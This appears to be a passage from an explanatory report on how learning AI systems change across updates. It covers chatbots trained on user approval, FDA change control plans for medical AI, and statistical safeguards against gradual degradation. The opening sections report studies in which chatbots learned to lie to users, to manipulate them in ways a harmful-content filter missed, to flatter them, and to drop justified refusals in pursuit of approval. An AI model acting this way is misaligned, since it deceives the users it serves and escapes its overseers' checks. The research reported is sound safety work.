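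Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to talk people out of making them, which the filter missed. For instance, the chatbot would ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

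The use of simulated users is a serious limitation. A model playing a gullible person may be easier to win over than a real gullible person, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. Their main reply is that the effect requires only a small minority of users to be gullible. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) provides some evidence that this minority exists, reproducing a real exchange in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

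*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looked for cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. In roughly 50 instances, people sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written or suggested, and many immediately regretted it. In about 50 others, people came to believe elaborate falsehoods and often acted on them, and most expressed no regret. Such cases were very rare, but they show why approval is a poor guide here. Users may rate a draft before they regret sending it, and they have no reason to give a bad rating if they still believe a conspiracy theory.

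Meta has tested approval as a training signal on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three otherwise identical chatbots that gave the prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, Love reactions rose by 9.7% when the prediction's weight was 0.1 and by 28% when it was 0.3.

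The replies became more "positive and bubbly". Helpfulness and safety scores fell, although helpfulness fell only a little at the lower weight. When Han and colleagues pushed the signal too far, the chatbot began to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". It had learned to say goodbye because users often add a heart when they end a conversation warmly. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly. The same pressure could erode CodeBot's refusals, and here it appeared in a product with real users.

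### What a check before release has to measure

Developers trained both Meta's chatbots and the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments in batches, as most chatbot makers do, rather than updating them continuously during use. The models still learned the wrong things from the training signal. Periodic retraining does not make a bad signal safe, but it lets somebody examine each new version before the public uses it, and how much that helps depends on what they examine.

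Han and colleagues propose using their reward model to help decide which versions of the chatbot to release, since its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions across ten earlier versions. Used alone, the model would have favoured the version that received 28% more Love reactions, despite its lower scores for helpfulness and safety, so they recommend testing those qualities separately. A release test that measures the same thing as the training signal can't show that the signal was a bad one, even if it confirms that training worked.

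Separate tests can also miss harmful behaviour if they are too general. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and the scores were often barely different from before training. For the model that targeted 2% of users, they had not changed at all. Adding safety examples to the training data improved some models' scores, but those models still gave harmful advice. The researchers conclude that developers should inspect a model's replies to the kinds of users and requests it was trained on, because the harmful behaviour appears there. Outside testers usually cannot do this, since the developer holds the conversations.

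## How do medical regulators let an approved algorithm change?

In the United States, the FDA authorises a particular design of a medical device and must agree again before the maker changes it in an important way. The maker therefore often can't decide alone what to test before releasing a new version, as a chatbot's developer can. Since December 2022, the law has let makers seek agreement to several changes at once by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the planned changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can later make those changes without asking again.

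The arrangement works best for a locked device that its maker updates in tested steps. The FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves, but it is unclear whether any authorised device updates itself.

### Why device law favoured locked algorithms

Most devices that the FDA reviews reach the market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) notification, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for devices that have no predicate but do not carry the highest risk. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence.

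All three routes give a maker permission to sell a particular design. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker must file a new notification before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or before a major change in its intended use. The rule for PMA devices is broader and, with some exceptions, requires a supplementary application for every change that affects safety or effectiveness, significantly or not.

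These rules don't forbid learning. The maker first judges whether a change is significant, and if a change to a 510(k) device isn't, the maker only has to document it. But the rules depend on someone at the company planning a change and considering its effects before making it. This works for an infusion pump whose engineers revise the design every few years. An algorithm that retrains itself overnight has already changed by the time anyone can judge whether the change was significant. If it was, the company has been selling a device that the FDA never authorised, a problem it can avoid by locking the algorithm.

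In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA expected many changes to AI software to involve retraining on new data or altering the algorithm's structure. Both kinds of change would normally need FDA review. The agency also acknowledged that the traditional regulatory approach "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies".

### From a proposal to a statute

In that paper, the FDA proposed that makers describe future changes in advance. In this description, the "pre-specifications" would set out what might change, and the "algorithm change protocol" would set out how the maker would develop, test and control each change. The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to carry out the proposal in full.

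On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker no longer needs a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may require such a plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended. In an FDA webinar (*Final Guidance*, 2025), officials stressed that section 515C covers every type of device, so a maker of ordinary hardware can use it too.

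The statute also limits what a plan can do. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The 2019 paper discussed more ambitious changes, such as extending software for adults to children, or adapting an algorithm that finds one type of cancer to find another. The FDA now thinks it would struggle to judge most such changes in advance. It also generally expects a plan to stay within the device's "indications for use", the conditions and patients for which the maker may promote it.

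Another clause applies when a company wants to sell a new device on the ground that it is equivalent to one with a plan. The company must compare its device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not with a version the maker has since changed under the plan. A changed version can serve as the predicate, the device used for comparison, only after it has gone through its own 510(k). Without this clause, a version the FDA had never examined could become the standard for other devices.

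The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version on December 4, 2024. The pre-specifications became the "description of modifications", the algorithm change protocol became the "modification protocol", and the FDA added a third part, the "impact assessment".

In August 2025 the FDA reissued the guidance. The change seems to have been political rather than technical. The agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025). The December 2024 text had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from a Biden executive order. It had also cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, partly for a list of characteristics, such as religion and disability, that makers might consider when checking their data for bias. Summaries of the new text by two law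 firms, Ballard Spahr (2025) and Knobbe Martens, describe no new approach to the plans.

### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and it considers three types suitable. The maker may retrain the algorithm on new data of the same kind to improve its measured performance. It may extend the device to new inputs, such as scanners from another manufacturer. It may also adapt the device to a group of patients it was always intended for but on whom the maker previously had too little data. "Improve the algorithm as data become available" would be too vague, because it doesn't make clear which test would show that the maker had done it.

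The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change, in four parts:

- **Data management** covers how the maker will collect new cases, establish the right answer for each, and divide them between training and testing. Developers should have no access to the test cases, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. If the maker plans to reuse test cases, the FDA asks how it will keep developers from learning too much about them. Otherwise they could end up fitting each new version to the test.
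- **Retraining** covers which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the pass mark, all of which the maker fixes in advance.
- **Update procedures** cover how a new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, how it will monitor the results, and whether it can roll the update back.

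The FDA wants each new version tested against both the original device and the most recent version. In the spam filter example, only a comparison with the original would have shown the total effect of the small changes.

If a new version fails its test, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version. The maker may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

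Some of the FDA's questions about updates have no easy answers, such as whether users may decline an update, and whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the new version and tell those patients if their results differ in a way that matters. A hospital might find that a scan it called normal last year now looks suspicious. Rechecking old scans could save a patient's life, but false alarms could also force the hospital to recall many people.

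The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. The maker must also consider how each change affects the others and the combined effect of making them all. This should reveal changes that are harmless separately but not together. For instance, retraining could make an algorithm more sensitive to faint marks on an image, and a newly supported scanner might produce more of those marks.

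Under a plan, the maker must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own files. The FDA reviews the method beforehand but does not see the result before release. Even if the maker files a new submission later, the FDA does not intend to reassess changes that followed the plan. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the maker's quality system, the procedures and records it uses to control its products. The FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if the company's manufacturing controls break the rules, and it can sometimes withhold clearance of a plan in a 510(k) for the same reason.

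It also depends on inspections, and the FDA has fewer people to support them. A ProPublica analysis, cited in the FDA Group's newsletter, found that since the start of the Trump administration the agency had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections. The centre that reviews devices had lost over 20% of its staff.

### Labels, versions and broken plans

The FDA recommends that the maker state on the label that the device contains machine learning and has an authorised plan, since an update may change how the device performs or what inputs it needs. As the maker carries out changes, it should update the label with what it changed and how, which data it used, and how the device now performs. It should not describe planned changes as if they had already happened, because a doctor who believed that a monitor already produced fewer false alarms might trust it too much.

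If a device carries a unique device identifier, a code that distinguishes it from other products, each new version or model needs a new identifier. This helps with incidents that nobody can replay. If a hospital reports a missed diagnosis, the maker can find out which version was in use, provided that the device changes in distinct steps. The FDA also asks makers how they will track adverse events for each update, and how doctors will see the version number when they read the device's output.

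An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. If a maker departs from the plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop the sales. The maker can skip a planned change, or file a new submission for it, without breaking the plan.

A maker can break the plan even when the change is on the list. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The maker retrains the model but has to determine the right answers by a different method from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. The pass mark is meaningful only if the maker measures performance in the way the FDA agreed to, because a company that could choose a new method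 after seeing the data could make almost any update pass.

### An example from intensive care

The first example in the guidance is a program that monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. To pass, a new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

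The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original device catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a margin of three percentage points. The maker must show that the new version catches at least 87%. In a test on 1,000 emergencies, the new version catches 895, or 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87.6% to 91.4%. The whole interval is above 87%, so the new version passes this part of the test.

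If the maker has only 200 emergencies and the program catches 179, the estimate is again 89.5%. But the interval now runs from about 85% to 94%, so the new version fails. It may be just as good, but the maker can't show it. This kind of rule requires the maker to prove that an update meets the standard, so a company with little data has to keep the old version.

Each update is compared with the original device, so the three-point margin limits the total loss across all updates.

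In the FDA's first scenario, the new version passes. The maker updates the label, informs users, files the evidence and releases the new version without a submission. In the second scenario, retraining leaves the false alarms and the sensitivity unchanged, but the maker notices that the program can now predict instability before it begins. Although this could help patients, the maker needs a new submission to advertise it, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Doctors would also use the program differently. An alarm about a patient who is already unstable calls for immediate action, but a prediction may lead doctors to treat someone who would have been fine.

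The guidance contains five other examples, all hypothetical, and most of them draw the line in a similar place.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity maintained | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analysis | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
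| Ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients at certain sites | The same retraining, judged by a different standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in some of the children it already covers |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |
| Cancer imaging with a drug | Faster detection at the same accuracy | New patients, or a different dose of the drug |

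The ultrasound example is the strictest. The device already covers children, and the maker only wants the label to say that it now works better for some of them. But the plan didn't mention this, so the maker has to go back to the FDA. A plan helps only with improvements the company foresaw, and companies often don't know what retraining will improve until they have done it.

The intensive-care example also doesn't address the feedback loop that Vaid and colleagues simulated. If the maker retrains on hospital records to reduce false alarms, the program may learn not to warn about patients like those its earlier warnings saved. The FDA asks makers how they will keep their data relevant as clinical practice changes, which could cover this problem. But its list of questions doesn't specifically include outcomes that the device itself altered, so a careful maker would have to add that question.

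### Devices that update themselves

A plan must state whether each change is automatic or manual, and whether it is uniform across devices or local to some of them. Every combination is possible. For instance, engineers could tune the product by hand for one hospital, or software could update every device at once.

The maker must explain which local conditions justify a local change, and the label must reflect the version each site has. In the FDA's example, the maker retrains the ventilator software for a group of patients and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies. The maker still does the retraining and testing, even though the change is local.

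The FDA says it "will consider" plans with automatic updates, which it describes as more complex, and urges makers to talk to its reviewers before submitting one. An official gave the same advice in the webinar and confirmed that the guidance covers devices that learn continuously. The FDA is inviting makers to negotiate, since it has not published a standard that a self-updating device could meet. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

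In principle, software could run the whole modification protocol by collecting cases, retraining a copy of the model, testing the copy on hidden data, and installing it only if it passed. Such a device would be adaptive but would still have a release gate. The test data would be hard to obtain. In intensive care, someone has to decide whether each patient really was unstable, and software can't always do that reliably. If the device reuses the same hidden cases every week, the model may come to fit those cases better than other patients.

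Updates are harder to test when an algorithm learns separately at each hospital. In the example above, the maker needed about 1,000 emergencies to show that a new version was good enough. A hospital that sees 200 a year would need about five years to test one update on its own patients. The maker could pool cases from many hospitals, but the pooled test wouldn't show whether the local version suits the hospital it was made for.

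The guidance applies to generative AI, which writes text or creates images, but contains no advice specific to it. In November 2025, *FDA Perspective* by Guerrieri (2025), who works at the FDA's digital health centre, listed open questions about plans for mental health devices that use generative AI. They included how specific the planned changes can be, what limits automatic updates need, and how to use labels to inform users when a device has changed by itself. A plan for an alarm can state a sensitivity and a false alarm rate, but it is much harder to state in advance everything that a program which talks to depressed patients must continue to do well.

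It isn't clear whether any authorised device already learns automatically in use. The FDA officials in the webinar named none, and none of the guidance's six examples involves a device that retrains itself. A device that changed itself significantly without a plan would need a new submission each time, so any device that lawfully learns in use almost certainly has a plan. Few devices do, which narrows the search.

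The one well-documented update suggests a cautious approach. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how its maker updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old one. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set, and the maker had to show that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients. The paper describes Fibresolve as a locked device. The plan made periodic retraining easier, but the device did not learn from the patients it was diagnosing.

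### How many makers use plans?

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. The FDA granted the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

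The researchers also checked what each plan disclosed.

| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

At least one element was therefore missing in about 12 of the 43 cases. The gaps are probably in what companies and the FDA published, not in what the FDA reviewed, because it would be odd for the agency to authorise a plan without the impact assessment it asks for. But doctors and hospitals can use only what is public, and without the list of planned changes they have little idea how the device may change.

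Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, while 33% used a message in the device's interface. A radiologist who works with a program every day is unlikely to reread its instructions each time the maker revises them. An on-screen message would at least warn users who have learned when to trust the old version, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had.

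Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. They found that companies with varying experience had obtained plans, so the process doesn't seem limited to large or experienced firms.

Some of the rules may discourage companies from using a plan. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so a company that expects few such changes gains little from it. A company that already sells a device without a plan must usually file a new submission to add one, and must generally file again to change the plan. If the FDA and the company can't agree on a plan during the review, the FDA may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan, so a company in a hurry to start selling has a good reason to withdraw it.

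Uptake may also be low because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024, near the end of the second of the study's three years. It could rise as companies see plans that worked. Still, the figures don't support the idea that regulation is holding back many devices that are ready to learn in use. Most makers haven't asked for a plan, even though plans are available for much simpler changes.

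### The UK, Canada and Japan

In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five principles for these plans, which Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* describes as a foundation for international rules. A plan should be limited in scope, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and designed for the product's whole life. The principles don't by themselves create a legal route for changes, so each country still has to decide which changes a maker may make without a new review.

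Canada has since included such plans in its own guidance for machine-learning devices. Japan acted before the United States. Since September 2020, its IDATEN scheme has let makers have a plan of changes confirmed in advance and then notify the authorities of each change instead of applying for a new approval. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. All of these schemes approve a range of changes in advance, and none allows a device to learn from its patients without restriction.

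### Is a plan the right kind of control?

In 2019, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen objected to the whole approach in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science*. They called the choice facing regulators the "update problem". Patients miss out on improvements if a regulator authorises only the version it reviewed, but a regulator that authorises an algorithm that can learn is approving something it hasn't seen. The four argued that regulators should focus less on plans for future changes and more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment. They thought the important test was whether the system remains reliable on new data and treats similar patients alike.

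It is hard to dispute this argument's point that a locked algorithm can become unreliable when its patients change, and that no plan for changing the algorithm would reveal the problem. The FDA seems to agree. Its 2025 draft guidance, as described in Guerrieri's presentation, recommends that makers of AI devices monitor performance after sale, because changes in input data can create risks that are difficult to notice. A PCCP should also include monitoring and, where possible, a way to return to an earlier version.

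But monitoring can't replace a test before release, since it detects a bad update only after patients have been exposed to it. Feedback loops can also make its results misleading, and when a disease takes years to develop, monitoring can't quickly show that a scan missed it. In late 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and what results should trigger a response. Until there are better answers, it makes sense for regulators to require a test first and monitoring afterwards. For a device that learns slowly from reliable outcomes, they could reasonably rely more on monitoring.

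The same four researchers, with Gerke as lead author, made a second objection in *The Need for a System View* (2020). The FDA reviews products, but their effect on patients depends on the whole system around them, including the doctors, their training and the hospital's routines. Two hospitals with the same locked algorithm can therefore get different results. *From Bench to Bedside* argues for a "true lifecycle approach" to medical AI and finds that the FDA's approach shares some of that philosophy but has a different focus.

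Updates strengthen this objection, because tests on stored images don't show how doctors who are used to the old version will work with the new one. The FDA asks makers whether tests on stored data are enough and whether they need to study how people use the changed device, but leaves the answer to be decided case by case. In the skin-lesion example, the maker adds support for two smartphones based only on technical tests, which seems reasonable because the doctor's task stays the same. A study with doctors would be much more valuable after retraining that changes which lesions the program gets wrong.

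Gerke and colleagues acknowledged that the main difficulty with their proposal is that agencies like the FDA are used to regulating products, not the practice of medicine. A maker can't control how every hospital trains its staff, and reviewing every hospital would be slow and expensive. The FDA does consider the surrounding system when a change to it is obvious enough. A version of the skin-lesion software that patients use themselves needs a new submission even if the algorithm is the same, because no doctor checks the program's answer before the patient acts on it.

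## How can a long series of updates be kept from making a system worse?

Under a predetermined change control plan, every update has to pass a test. A long series of updates can still make a device worse, because the small losses that each test allows can add up, and because a maker that runs many tests will eventually pass a bad version by chance. Statisticians can limit both risks, and in some cases they can prove that the limits hold. But the proofs rest on assumptions that often fail for real updates, especially the assumption that the maker soon learns the right answer for each case.

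### Small losses and lucky passes

Makers often require only that a new version be at most a fixed amount worse than a reference version, and seldom that it be better in every respect. Statisticians call this fixed amount a non-inferiority margin. The intensive-care alarm in the FDA's guidance had such a margin for sensitivity.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the maker compares each version with the one before it. Accuracy can then fall from the original 90% to 80% over ten updates, even though every update met the standard. If the maker instead compares each version with the original, every approved version must be at least 89% accurate.

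Even with that comparison, a worse version will sometimes pass by luck, because the test covers a limited number of cases. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n independent harmful versions passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% for ten versions and 92% for fifty.

Luck matters even more when a maker picks the best of several candidates and judges it on the same data, since the winner is often the candidate that happened to suit those data. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested this by accepting every update that raised the validation score, then checking it on data set aside from the start. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that had seemed to gain half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that had seemed to gain more than two points.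 A maker that releases many updates with tiny apparent gains is therefore the most likely to accept ones that don't help. When Sunaryono chose each update on one part of the data, judged it on another, and required a cautious estimate of the gain to exceed a minimum, the share fell to 1.7% or less.

### The bio-creep study

If each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one, the standard can slip from trial to trial. Researchers who run drug trials call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, asked whether this would happen to medical software under the FDA's 2019 proposal, which didn't specify the statistical rules for approving changes.

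In their simulations, a company proposes a new version at regular intervals, and an automatic policy approves or rejects it using data collected after the proposal. The software sorts patients into two groups, so the policy looks at sensitivity and specificity. A new version is acceptable if it is less than about five points worse on both measures and better on at least one. The company may propose anything, including bad versions. (Feng and colleagues point out that companies sometimes change a product only to extend a patent, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with it.)

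The table shows the sensitivity of the approved version in three of the simulations from the 2019 preprint by Feng, Emerson and Simon. The first two results columns give the sensitivity at the end, and the last gives the average over the whole period.

| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and improve | Proposals improve as data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
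| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with every approved version, on an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures alternating. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under the policy of comparing proposals only with the latest version, about nine of these updates passed and sensitivity fell by seven points.

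Comparing updates with the original software prevented that loss, but did badly in the second simulation. This comparison only keeps the software from becoming worse than it was at the start, and the original in that simulation was weak. Once the software had improved, the company could make it much worse and it would still beat the original. The policy approved more than 40 updates, and the software lost much of its improvement.

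The policy in the last row avoided both problems by requiring each new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. The drawback of caution appeared in the third simulation, where nearly all proposals were good and approving everything worked best. The cautious policies eventually reached almost the same accuracy, but patients had less accurate software in the meantime.

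### How to spend an error budget

The last policy in the table also controls luck. It limits the expected number of bad approvals within any window of 15 time points to 0.2, where a bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. It does this in four steps:

1. The policy starts with a budget of 0.2.
2. When the company proposes a version, the policy assigns part of the budget to testing it, say 0.04. This is the largest chance that the version will pass if it is bad, and the policy subtracts it from the budget.
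3. The policy compares the version with the approved versions in order, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. One share of the budget covers the whole sequence, because a bad version can pass only by getting through the first comparison that it ought to fail.
4. When the budget is empty, testing stops. The policy gets each share back once that test has dropped out of the window.

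With shares of 0.04, five tests can count against the budget at a time. The expected number of bad approvals can't exceed the sum of the shares, which is at most 0.2. This limits the rate of bad approvals, not the lifetime total, so the policy could make about two over 150 time points.

A variant of the policy lets the company earn a larger budget by proving that a version is better than the previous best. Feng and colleagues did not reward approval alone, because a company could gain approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good models. In the three simulations above, the variant did about as well as the original policy.

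The total can also stay limited over an unlimited number of updates if the shares shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. *SGM* (2025), a paper on software that modifies itself, proves that if the shares add up to no more than δ, the chance of ever accepting a harmful change is at most δ. The changes can depend on one another and on earlier results, but each test must be valid given everything that has happened before it.

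Small shares make it harder for good updates to pass. If a maker divides a 5% budget equally among fifty tests, each gets 0.1%. The maker then needs about two and a half times as many test cases as at 5% to keep an 80% chance of approving a given improvement. If the shares keep shrinking, later updates need still more, and a policy that never gets budget back will eventually approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy can't offer both indefinite protection and fast approval of good updates. They suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the policy.

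All these results assume that patients stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the protection in the bio-creep study holds only if the data come from one unchanging source. In a simulation where the better of two versions could later become the worse one, the budgeted policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. The limitation is awkward because a changing population is one of the main reasons to update.

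### Reusing the same test set

A budget works only if each test gives an unbiased estimate of how a version will perform on new patients. Reliable test cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse them. But developers learn something about those particular cases from every result. If they keep the changes that pass and drop those that fail, they will gradually fit the model to quirks of the test set, even without seeing any of the cases.

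Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately exploits a reused test set. The developer tried 50 modifications on a test set of 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer changed the weights of irrelevant inputs, and whenever a change passed, pushed the same weight further in that direction. When each test allowed a 10% chance of error, with no adjustment for reuse, at least one inferior model passed in 75% of the runs. The tests indicated that the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

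Their remedy starts by telling the developer only whether each version passed. The developer's next move can then depend only on the sequence of passes and failures so far, and over 15 tests there are 32,767 possible sequences that could precede a test. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them keeps the chance of any bad approval within 10%, whatever the developer does. But each then gets only about 0.0003%, which is so strict that hardly any good update would pass.

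Feng and colleagues get more out of the same budget in several ways. The maker can give larger shares to the situations it expects, and can recycle the share of any version that passes. Recycling is safe because the budget limits the chance of making at least one bad approval. If the approved version was good, there was no error, and if it was bad, the error has already happened, so later ones can't raise that chance. Successive versions also tend to be similar, so their chances of passing by luck overlap and the correction can be smaller. The maker can also write down in advance how it would update the model if it never saw a test result. The closer the real versions stay to that plan, the easier it is for good ones to pass.

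In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible tests, where retraining usually helped, two updates were approved on average under the equal division. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and the version with a written plan reached 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with the equal division. The methods ranked in the same order when predicting dangerously low blood pressure from real intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller.

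Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA, which describes the collaboration in *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, though the methods are not official policy. Using the methods would also require some discipline from developers, because a developer who is told only "rejected" doesn't know how far the version fell short or which patients it failed on, and so has little information to help fix it.

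### Learning from every patient within a proved limit

Another approach lets the system learn from each patient without testing every change first, but restricts what it can change. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) do this in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* by adding a small adjustable formula to a model that may itself be locked. In the simplest version, the formula multiplies the model's risk score by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the result to a probability, much like the film-review classifier. If the model has begun to overestimate everyone's risk, the formula learns to lower the predictions. It strongly favours the original predictions at first and moves away from them only as outcomes arrive.

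The guarantee compares this system with the original model left unchanged. Both receive a penalty for each patient, and the penalty is larger when they gave a lower probability to what actually happened. Feng and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the learning system's average penalty can exceed the original model's. In their main test, they set the starting presumption so that the excess could be at most 5% of the original model's initial penalty. The proof makes no assumption about how patients change over time and would hold even if an adversary chose the data. In this respect, the guarantee is much stronger than the protection in the bio-creep study.

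It is possible because the formula has so few adjustable numbers. Ignoring constants, the limit for the simpler of the two methods is (d/T) × log(1 + T/d), where d is the number of adjustable numbers and T is the number of patients. After 500 patients, going from 2 adjustable numbers to 20 makes the limit about six times looser. For a neural network that updates all its weights, the limit would be meaningless.

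The researchers tested the system on 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020, predicting which patients would be diagnosed with the lung disease COPD. Diagnoses became less common, so the original model's probabilities became less accurate. Recalibration cut its average calibration error from 1.53 to 0.69 with the simpler method and to 0.45 with one that allows for changes in the patient population. It barely improved the ranking of patients, raising the AUC from 0.904 to about 0.907. When the formula could also use a second model that the researchers regularly retrained, the AUC rose to about 0.925. The retrained model had nearly the same AUC on its own, but its probabilities were less accurate and it had no guarantee.

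The limit applies to the average over all patients and the whole period. In a simulation where the retrained model suddenly got worse, the combined system also got worse before it recovered, and the guarantee doesn't protect patients who arrive before the recovery. It also doesn't cover each group of patients separately. In another simulation, recalibration reduced the error for both a large and a small group, but the small group's error remained more than three times the large group's. A maker can get a guarantee for each group by running a separate copy of the formula for each one, but each copy then has fewer patients to learn from.

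### Late and misleading labels

All of these methods need correct outcomes soon. The bio-creep study mentions a blood test for cancer that its maker, GRAIL, was evaluating against doctors' diagnoses within 30 months. If the company proposed a new version every month, it would have thirty more versions waiting for evaluation before it had complete results for the first. The test result may also affect which patients doctors investigate, so the records could miss some cancers. Feng, Emerson and Simon left for future work the problem of software that changes the outcomes it predicts.

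The recalibration guarantee holds for any sequence of data, but it has the same weakness. In the earlier intensive-care example, the model's warnings saved so many patients that the records showed a 20% risk of death instead of 40%. Recalibration would lower the model's prediction to 20%. The penalty would fall because it depends on the records, and the guarantee would still hold, but the alarm would stop going off for patients who needed it.

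Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest waiting until doctors have corrected missed diagnoses, which helps with errors in the records but slows learning. A hospital could withhold the model's predictions for a random group of patients to find out what would have happened without the model. That would be hard to justify when a prediction might save a life, and statistical methods that avoid withholding predictions need their own assumptions.

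### Agents that propose their own updates

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and can rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools. An agent can propose changes much faster than a device maker, so small losses and updates that pass tests by chance can add up sooner.

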